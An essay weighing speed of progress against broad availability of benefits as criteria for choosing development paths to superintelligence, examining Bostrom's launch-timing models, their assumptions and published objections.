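# Speed of progress and broad availability of benefits as criteria for judging paths to advanced AI

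## The two criteria and where they come from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. A development path is a way AI could develop toward superintelligence. It covers the pace of development, the order in which technologies appear, who owns them, what safeguards apply and who may use the results. Governments, companies and researchers compare these paths by different criteria, including how fast progress is and how widely its benefits reach people. These two are easy to confuse because faster progress can seem to mean that everybody benefits sooner.

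Suppose, for illustration, that a government can back one of two paths. On the first, superintelligence exists in 2032, but its owner sells its services to a few thousand rich clients, and most people get nothing from it until 2057. On the second, it arrives in 2045, and by 2050 most people in the world can get the medicines, teaching and cheap goods it makes possible. The first path produces superintelligence thirteen years earlier, but the second benefits most people seven years earlier, so which path is faster depends on which of these the government measures. An ordinary person who expects to die in 2053 has reason to prefer the second path, because they would probably live to benefit from it.

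Part of the disagreement over such choices is about whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two views. On the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of people who already exist count. On the impersonal view, the interests of all possible future generations count too, including people whose existence depends on what we do now. The main danger on the first view is that existing people will die, from whatever cause. On the second, it is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

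The person-affecting view often favours speed, but how strongly depends on what other prospects existing people have of living much longer. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on an earlier book of Bostrom's, gives the basic reason for favouring speed: people alive today are at risk of dying within the century, and advanced technology might save them. The notes add that once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life by some specific technology, existing people have a great deal to lose and should fear a catastrophe again.

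### A direction of change, without a ranking

The criterion that joins speed to availability comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), which Bostrom wrote with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Carrick Flynn at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The first version dates from December 2016, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn revised it in 2018, and Oxford University Press published it in 2020 as a chapter in a collection on the ethics of AI.

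They assume rather than argue that superintelligence may arrive this century, that cheap machines could then do almost all human work, and that economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. They then ask what good policy would look like in such a world.

Bostrom and colleagues look for the direction in which the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift people's existing positions on equality, growth, liberty and other goals. They do not argue for a moral theory or try to settle the disagreements between those positions. If X is the emphasis that someone now gives to a goal, and Y is the special circumstances, they seek a function f_Y such that f_Y(X) is the emphasis the same person should give to that goal once Y holds. Their example is economic equality. The function might add something to X, so that everyone, egalitarian or not, should care about equality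 somewhat more than before. Or it might change what equality means, because some kinds of inequality could stop mattering while others come to matter more.

They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, the way a weather map shows the wind at every place. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way to move from there.

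This only works if the arrows form a pattern. The paper concedes that if every ideology needed its own adjustment, the function would be "nothing more than a lookup table". It also leaves out any arrow that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give two countries more reason to attack each other, but no one wants "attack each other more" as general advice.

The result is a list of twelve criteria in four groups:

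- Efficiency, or the size of what there is to share: expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization (the ability to impose drastic controls if nothing less would avert a catastrophe); and non-turbulence.
- Allocation: universal benefit, on which everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gain; "epsilon-magnanimity", which means satisfying many modest values once that costs only a tiny fraction of all resources; and continuity.
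- Population: preventing the mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and a policy for creating new beings.
- Process: wisdom and technical understanding in whoever governs the transition; speed and decisiveness; and adaptability.

The authors do not claim that the list is complete, and they do not rank the criteria. They write that a strong proposal would do well on all of them, but this offers limited help when criteria conflict. The enormous room for growth is a reason to give progress more weight, as the chance of extinction is for safety. A minister who makes both adjustments still does not know whether to accept a year's delay that would make the technology somewhat safer, because the method gives the direction of each adjustment but not its size.

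### What "expeditious progress" requires

The criterion has two components. Component (a) concerns policies that lead "with high probability" to the "eventual development of safe superintelligence" and to its use in tapping new sources of wealth. It sets no deadline, so a path that reaches safe superintelligence in 2150 can satisfy it as fully as one that gets there in 2032. If hurrying lowers the odds that the result is safe, the later path satisfies it better.

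Component (b) introduces speed. It calls for "speedy AI progress, such that" socially beneficial products and applications become widely available "in a timely fashion". "Such that" could mean that progress should be fast and wide availability will follow, or that progress should be fast enough for useful products to reach people in time. On either reading, (b) ties speed to products that people can get, and it sets no date for superintelligence. A path could satisfy (b) if useful products came in good time from much weaker systems, but not if capability advanced quickly while its products stayed with a few clients.

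Wide availability is a slightly odd fit for the efficiency group, since who gets what is normally a question of allocation. One way to explain its placement is through the definition Bostrom and colleagues adopt, under which an outcome is inefficient if some other possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. Software costs little to copy, so keeping a useful program from people who could use it at no one's expense is inefficient in this sense. The argument is weaker for goods that are expensive to make, and it gives no reason to share the wealth in component (a), whose distribution the criterion doesn't address.

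The argument behind this criterion gives more weight to timing than the criterion itself appears to. Bostrom and colleagues want life originating on Earth to "eventually" reach its full potential, but they also want progress to come, preferably, "soon enough" for people now alive, or whoever is applying the criteria, to enjoy some of the benefits. They suggest that technology to free human lifespan from biological ageing would plausibly come not long after superintelligence. For anyone who cares much about their own survival or their family's, the value of a path may therefore depend "quite sensitively" on whether it is fast enough to save them. Even without longer lives, existing people would gain from a much higher standard of living in their last years.

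That is a reason to want superintelligence itself early, but the wording of component (b) leaves this out and covers only products and applications. The list of criteria alone therefore understates the importance the paper gives to early arrival. The paper notes, however, that people who care little about additional years far in the future might prefer to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, since its arrival may bring a period of heightened danger.

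The authors say only that how to weigh "eventually" against "soon enough" depends on an actor's values. That is a fair answer, but it brings their method close to the lookup table they wanted to avoid. The same special circumstances give a seventy-year-old who wants to live longer a strong reason to prefer haste, and someone who cares mostly about the next million years a strong reason to make sure that nothing goes wrong.

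*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a careful forum summary of the 2018 version, reduces expeditious progress to taking hold of "our cosmic endowment", the resources of the reachable universe, "and the sooner the better". This paraphrase drops the products and the people who were to have them. It also drops safety, though the summary lists that separately as the next criterion.

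The preference has also changed from "soon enough" to "the sooner the better." "Soon enough" implies a deadline. If a treatment reaches a patient before the disease kills her, she survives, and it matters much less whether it came one year before or five. Under "the sooner the better," every year counts. This view has some merit, because people have different deadlines. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, so each day of delay is too late for someone, and across the whole population it is nearly true that sooner is always better. But this argument concerns when help reaches people, which is a separate question from when someone secures the resources of distant galaxies.

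Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn titled the 2016 draft *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* and presented it more plainly than the revision. Its abstract already derives criteria from the distinctive features of the transition but does not mention a vector field. According to the forum notes, the revision added that idea to the title and the body, rewrote the opening, renamed the group "Mode" as "Process" and expanded its single criterion, "Responsibility and wisdom", into three. The notes record no change to expeditious progress, but their author did not compare the versions section by section, so this is only weak evidence that the criterion did not change.

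### What people mean by speed

Speed of progress most commonly means the date of arrival, the year in which superintelligence first exists. Even this is imprecise. Bostrom models the launch as a single event but grants that there may be no such moment, only a continuous run of advances, deployments and integration into the economy.

The yearly rate of capability gain is distinct from the arrival date. Two paths can both reach superintelligence in 2045, one through steady improvement and the other through fifteen years of little progress followed by a surge, and they would be very different to live through. Bostrom and colleagues point out that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to design and establish, and a surge leaves no time for that. Their criterion of "speed and decisiveness" concerns how fast governments can act rather than how fast AI advances, and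 they allow that a society could satisfy it by slowing AI development enough for slower decision-making to cope.

Another kind of speed is the pace of rollout, which is how quickly an existing capability comes into use. A laboratory can build quickly and release slowly, so a path can't always be described as simply fast or slow. Bostrom recommends something like this for many of the cases in the 2026 paper, using the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The recommendation is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and then pause briefly before full deployment.

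Lastly, people use "speed" to mean how abrupt the final jump is. In an essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one lasts years or decades. They think a slow takeoff would probably turn out better, because safety researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, and concern would spread through society as the danger became imminent, which might multiply the work on safety by hundreds. More developers would probably also have comparable systems, so the outcome would depend less on any one of them. These reasons don't bear on when the takeoff should begin.

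The date AGI arrives does not by itself determine how abruptly it becomes superintelligent. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a workshop held in San Francisco that year, records an argument for hurrying. On that argument, an early arrival is gentler because a later AGI would have more powerful hardware available and so be more likely to improve itself to superintelligence within weeks, days or even hours. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27* count faster hardware progress as a cause of both earlier arrival and a faster final jump. The two claims are compatible because both attribute an abrupt jump to the stock of computing power in existence when the decisive software appears. That stock can be large because chips improved quickly or because the software came late.

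Abrupt progress can also affect who benefits, through a mechanism described in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. While progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress accelerates sharply because AI has begun to improve itself, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead. Customers and governments would then have no comparable rival to turn to. The leader might still choose to share the benefits, but it would be free not to.

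### What people mean by availability

Broad availability means that most people can obtain useful AI products and their results, and put them to use. For example, a patient who takes a drug that an AI system designed benefits from AI without using a computer. Availability depends on whether a company sells the product, and also on its price, its delivery and whether people are able to use it.

Access to AI products differs from access to the technology itself. A country whose hospitals rent a foreign AI service has the product, but if the supplier withdraws it, the country can't replace it because it lacks the computing power, the data and perhaps the skills. Receiving a share of the wealth from AI differs from both kinds of access. A government could tax the owner of a superintelligent system and send every citizen a cheque while hardly anyone had access to the system.

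*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, draws nearly the same distinctions. It lists sharing AI resources such as computing power or data, expanding access to AI systems, and transferring part of the financial proceeds. It also lists motives for sharing, which do not all favour the same form. Cheap access or money may be enough if the aim is inclusive growth. If the aim is technological self-determination for poorer countries, money from abroad does little, and subscribing to someone else's system may deepen their dependence.

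Component (b) of expeditious progress is about products and applications. It does not require that anyone outside the developer hold the technology, and elsewhere in their list Bostrom and colleagues allow strict suppression of the spread of dangerous technology if the alternative is catastrophe. Nor does (b) require that everyone gain. Universal benefit covers that, as compensation for risk. A product could be "widely available" even if a billion people cannot afford it. This is a practical concern, since Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current course risks excluding billions of people from meaningful access to its benefits, especially outside the rich countries.

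### Four cases

The opening example can be extended to four paths, each either fast or slow and either wide or narrow. Superintelligence arrives in 2032 on the fast paths and in 2045 on the slow ones. On the wide paths, most people can obtain its main products within five years of its arrival, while on the narrow ones this takes twenty-five years.

| Path | Superintelligence exists | Most people can benefit |
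|---|---|---|
| Fast and narrow | 2032 | 2057 |
| Fast and wide | 2032 | 2037 |
| Slow and wide | 2045 | 2050 |
| Slow and narrow | 2045 | 2070 |

The date in the last column is the arrival date plus the lag before wide use. A slow and wide path reaches most people before a fast and narrow one if the lag it saves is longer than the delay in its arrival. Here its lag is twenty years shorter and it arrives thirteen years later. If the fast and narrow path had needed only fifteen years to reach most people, it would have reached them first, in 2047.

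The fast and narrow path is best for someone who cares only that superintelligence exists early. It can meet component (a) if the system is safe, but it fails (b). It also serves most people now alive badly, even though concern for them is the usual reason for wanting speed. If people keep dying at today's rate, roughly 430 million will die between 2050, when the slow and wide path would have reached most people, and 2057. Medicine would not have saved all of them, and a few thousand rich clients would have benefited greatly in the meantime. Still, on these dates, and if the paths are equally safe, the person-affecting view favours the slower path. A generous tax on the owner would weaken this conclusion, since money would then reach people whom the products did not.

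The fast and wide path seems to do best on both criteria and would be the best choice if nothing else differed, so the objections to it come from the other criteria on the list. Component (a) requires a high probability of *safe* superintelligence, and a path that meets the 2032 date by skipping safety work may fail it while easily passing (b). The non-turbulence criterion is about giving laws, schools and labour markets time to adjust, and five years from first existence to general use is very little. The risk also depends on what is made widely available. Giving everyone the system that designed a cancer drug is riskier than giving everyone the drug, because the system might also design a pathogen.

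On the slow and wide path, most people wait thirteen years longer than they would on the fast and wide one. At today's rate, about 800 million people die in that time. Anyone who recommends the delay on person-affecting grounds has to show that it improves safety enough to outweigh those deaths. On the impersonal view, even a modest cut in existential risk easily outweighs a thirteen-year delay. Whether the path satisfies component (b) depends on what "timely" means and on what happens before 2045. If useful but less powerful AI spreads through clinics and schools in the 2030s, the path may satisfy (b) long before superintelligence exists.

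Few people favor the slow and narrow path, yet it can meet component (a) in full, because safe superintelligence eventually arrives and opens up new sources of wealth. If the extra years before 2045 made a catastrophe much less likely, someone taking the impersonal view could prefer this path to the fast and wide one, provided that the superintelligence's owner did not use the long monopoly to entrench a bad future. But most people alive today would wait until 2070 for benefits that the fast and wide path would bring them in 2037, and many would die before receiving them.

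## The case for speed from the interests of people alive today

The main reason for wanting superintelligence soon is that it might save people now alive. The fullest statement of this argument is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which he circulated in February 2026. The paper is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom responds that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

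His argument runs as follows:

1. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and people will go on dying if nobody builds superintelligence.
2. Aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that acts as its makers intend, could end most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.
3. Only the interests of people who already exist count.
4. Delay therefore costs lives, and anyone who proposes it has to show that the safety it buys is worth more.

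Bostrom adopts the third premise for the sake of analysis and doesn't defend it. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, he told critics that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so was worth working out separately.

Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery rather than, as some writers do, to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. A patient with severe heart disease may live several more months without a bypass operation, but his small daily risk of death adds up. He could die during the operation, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He also has to choose when to have it, because a more skilful surgeon may become available later, but he may not live that long.

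### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. People would then live an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) · 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

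The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

Here m0 is background mortality, the yearly chance of dying of ordinary causes without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, the limit rises to 99.7%.

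These limits depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit at equal quality would be 33.3%, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years gives an expected 40. Even that limit is startling, since it means accepting a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for two more decades each.

Bostrom treats a failed launch as universal death and gives it a value of zero. He notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make the tolerable chance of misalignment higher. But one commenter on his forum post pointed out that a launch could also end in something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the system. Such an outcome would need a negative value, which the model doesn't allow. Even a modest chance of it could greatly lower the tolerable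 chance of misalignment, depending on how bad the outcome was and how long it lasted.

### When to launch

A developer could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and safety work reduces this risk by a constant fraction g each year. The continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% annual reduction gives r ≈ 0.105. After t years, the risk is p0 · e^(−rt).

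A person's expected life then has two parts, the years lived during the wait and the years after a successful launch, for those who survive until then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The waiting time that makes this total as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay and the best choice is to launch at once.

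If m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and the risk falls 10% a year, it is best to launch at once when the starting risk is 5%, to wait about 8 months when it is 20%, and to wait about 9.4 years when it is 50%. The table gives the best wait for other cases. Its last column, which follows from the same formula, shows the risk that remains on the launch date whenever it is best to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at launch after a wait |
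|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A forum reader who recoded the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

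Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If risk falls quickly, the safety work is soon done, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but meaningfully.

If risk falls 10% a year, a world that starts at 20% risk and one that starts at 95% both launch when risk reaches about 18.6%, because at that level the loss from waiting another year equals the gain. During that year 2.5% of people die, each of whom would have had an 81.4% chance of a very long life from an immediate launch. This is a loss of about 2.03% of the total value at stake. Safety work lowers the risk by about 1.96 percentage points, and the extra year of ordinary life makes up the remaining 0.07.

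So the starting danger determines how long people wait, but not the risk they finally take. That risk is nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths, which is hard to reconcile with component (a) of expeditious progress because that component requires safe superintelligence "with high probability".

It also follows that a single safety breakthrough may not make the launch any safer. If a new technique halves the risk overnight, from 80% to 40%, the best launch date on the 10% row comes about six and a half years earlier, and the risk on that date is still 18.6%. Only a lasting increase in the rate of safety progress reduces it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier model of the same trade-off, similarly found that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their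 own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

The short waits also depend on a questionable figure for background mortality. Setting m0 at 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. But the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The figures differ because the model assumes the same chance of dying at every age, while real deaths are concentrated among the old.

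This hardly matters for a choice between now and never, which depends only on the totals of 40 and 1,400 years. It matters a great deal for a short delay, because the harm of waiting depends on how many people die in the meantime. With an annual death rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5%, the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% becomes about 11 years instead of 8 months. The lower rate is somewhat too low, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but over a single decade their death rate stays much closer to 0.75% than to 2.5%. The person-affecting argument therefore supports haste considerably less than Bostrom's tables suggest.

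### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom varies several other assumptions. These are the best waits when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same discount, and later life twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
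| The same discount, and later life ten times as good | At once | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| The same discount, later life twice as good, and some risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting here means valuing a year of life less the further off it is, apart from the chance of not living to see it. It weakens the case for speed because most of the years to be gained are centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. This lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to about 44%. If safety work achieves nothing, someone who discounts at this rate should never launch at a risk of 50%, although that risk is easily acceptable under the simplest model.

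Better quality of life after the launch favours going sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, no improvement in quality of life, however large, justifies an immediate launch if the risk is above about 34%. Once the improvement is large enough, the choice depends on the chance of getting it at all, and safety work raises that chance faster than ordinary deaths reduce it.

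A large gain in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If later life is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7. Without the gain in quality, the same changes lengthen it from 10.4 years to 11.3 and then 12.5.

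To allow for risk aversion, Bostrom makes each extra year of life count for less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He values x years of life at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. For a 50% starting risk, this lengthens the wait in the table from 6.7 years to 8.4, and Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

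But γ = 0.26 implies fairly mild risk aversion. Leaving discounting aside, a person with this value would refuse a coin flip between death and twice their remaining years, but accept one between death and 2.6 times their remaining years. Even at γ = 0.35, the most cautious value Bostrom tries, they would accept at about 2.9 times, so someone with 40 years left would take a coin flip between death and 116 years. Plenty of people would surely refuse, and estimates based on ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people value a thousand years.

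### Priority to the worst off

The best date also differs from person to person. An old or sick person may not live through a delay, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. If safety work cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year, then under the timing formula a person with about a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept a risk of nearly 50%. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a launch. She loses almost nothing by waiting another year, so she should prefer to wait as long as safety work is still making progress, at least until her own death rate begins to climb.

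Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that on such a view superintelligence should come sooner than his other models imply, though he offers no figures. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from taking the risk and are less able to wait for it to fall. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

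The result also depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old get more weight and the best date moves earlier, whereas if it is people who have lived few years so far, the young get more weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second measure with the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a drug that could keep one of them alive until fifty. It seems wrong to him that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim to the drug just for having lived fewer years.

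On one view, a life is complete at around seventy, so dying earlier is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. This view would favour much longer delays, because the old would have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom thinks its proponents mistake the hardships of old age for a limit on the value of living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is evidence that very old people value their lives even in poor health, though it doesn't show how much anyone would value life after 800 years.

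Bostrom's argument about the poor also assumes that they would get the treatments. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but puts such questions outside the scope of the paper. If the poor would get the treatments last, they have less reason to want an early launch than his argument implies.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time until AGI is technically ready from any deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use its abilities in their work, and to slow later as they run out of tractable problems.

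He models this by assuming that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2% a year after that. Risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, which would take about six years at 10% a year.

In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and risk falls 10% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 3 years for 80%. The first two figures recur throughout his results because that is when the assumed rate of safety progress drops. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends largely on assuming that safety work will go very well for a short time and then slow down. This is plausible, but Bostrom has no data for it. If the most useful work on a finished system took five years,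 the best pause would be much longer.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up progress towards AGI as well. With a starting risk of 20% in the same scenario, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, five years ahead of schedule, and then delay deployment for 1.3 years, so that it comes 3.7 years early. If AGI would otherwise be twenty years away and risk falls only 5% a year until then, deploying early is best even at a starting risk of 99%. In this model, hurrying gives up some of the safety work that would have come before AGI but never creates new danger, for example by starting a race or pushing careful people out, which makes acceleration look better than it probably is.

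These results are the basis for the advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom thinks policy should concentrate on the pause, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or governments may be able to decide how long the pause lasts. The best pause would be shorter if background mortality rose, for instance because nearly finished systems helped people make biological weapons. With a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate would cut the best pause from 3 years to 1.3. A medical breakthrough that reduced mortality would lengthen it.

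The length of the pause also doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In another version, developers don't know how risky their system is and test it each time safety work has reduced the risk by a further 20%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its actual chance of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help. In the scenario with AGI five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom says they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

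In every version, death rates fall on the day of deployment, as though everyone got the new treatments at once. If the main treatments instead took 25 years to reach people after a safe launch, and background mortality were 1/40 per year, the average person could expect about 770 more years of life instead of 1,400, because nearly half of those alive at the launch would die before the treatments came. In this argument, getting treatments to people a year sooner is worth about as much as building superintelligence a year sooner, and it takes no time away from safety research. For someone who accepts Bostrom's premises, faster rollout of proven medicines is therefore the better way to save the same lives, unless the rollout brings dangers of its own.

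### Objections to the premises

One commenter on Bostrom's post asked why everyone should expect a longer life, when perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get one. In that case, a successful launch would raise average life expectancy by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If one person in a hundred received the treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and under the simple model a launch would be worth up to a 25% risk of killing everyone. But the other 99 would bear that risk with no gain in life expectancy, so a gain in total years of life doesn't by itself show that a launch is good for most people.

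A related objection starts from Bostrom's remark that his risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter compared a procedure that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years with a gamble that has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Both average 42 years per person, so they score the same, but most people would find the procedure monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, since the procedure at least leaves survivors.

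Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He also suggested that actively killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers matched, and that some people object to the extreme inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries. The point about inequality separates the two cases. The distinction between killing and allowing is less helpful, because a developer who launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone does more than allow technology to progress. The commenter also applied the objection to the later models, because they too accept a substantial remaining risk at the best launch date.

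Another critic objected that earlier generations, who were also going to die, could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. This overstates what the model allows. If the choice is between 40 ordinary years and a chance at 1,400, that chance must be at least 2.9%, so a medieval king with a one-in-a-million elixir should have declined. But under the model, a generation with a 5% chance of very long lives and a 95% chance of extinction should have accepted, and if many generations had done so, we would almost certainly not exist. Anyone who is glad that those generations would have refused has a reason to doubt that only existing people's years of life count.

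Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of life-years leaves out other things existing people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes, as though a social planner were deciding when to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. The comparison also raises the question of whether anyone has asked for the patient's consent. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

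Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours haste, and in the paper he suggests that the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world better, since most technology is already a black box to its users. He had more difficulty with the wish that the world should not end, which he said belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had "(lamely)" left for possible future work. This leaves a serious gap even on the person-affecting view, because people alive today have this wish.

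A forum reader estimated how much such a wish could matter. With a starting risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, a purely selfish person would do best to launch in 8 months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, leaving 1,008 years, could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. Those willing to give up half could wait at least 28 years in every case the reader examined in which safety work makes any progress.

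Life expectancy changes little around the best launch date, so even this small concession moves the date a long way. At this starting risk, launching immediately lowers life expectancy by less than one year out of 1,120 compared with the selfish optimum. The exact dates in the tables therefore deserve little trust, and modest concern for anyone or anything beyond one's own lifespan can justify a decade's delay. Full concern for future generations favors safety much more strongly.

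### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the date. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause that would be good in theory could go badly in practice.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would help. If campaigners' calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, people will take later warnings less seriously. A campaign could also radicalise some of its supporters, or provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining the researchers who study them.

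Other failures would move the danger elsewhere. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work from civilian companies to the military, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. Governments could also conclude from the campaign that AI is worth racing for.

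Bad regulation could delay useful products without reducing the serious risks. A pause could also cause a recession and leave people fighting over limited resources. The world would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, and enforcing the pause might require a system of control that made governments more totalitarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended.

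Finally, a pause might never end, because each new group of decision-makers might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off.

A critic on the forum replied that many of these cases describe attempts at a pause that fail, and that a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. The critic added that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. This fairly answers anyone who uses the list to argue that a well-run pause would be harmful. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider how likely it is to be well run. Bostrom's list doesn't settle that, because he gives no probabilities and doesn't also list the ways acceleration could go wrong. He does allow that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety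 work.

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he put the current lead at "a small number of months". That might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause in his model, but it would be too short for the 1.3-year one. A longer pause would require rivals to stop as well. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

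## How the case changes when future generations count

The impersonal view also counts future generations, who could vastly outnumber the people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published more than twenty years before Bostrom's paper on timing, concludes that counting them favours safety over speed, even though a delay postpones all the lives that an advanced civilisation could support.

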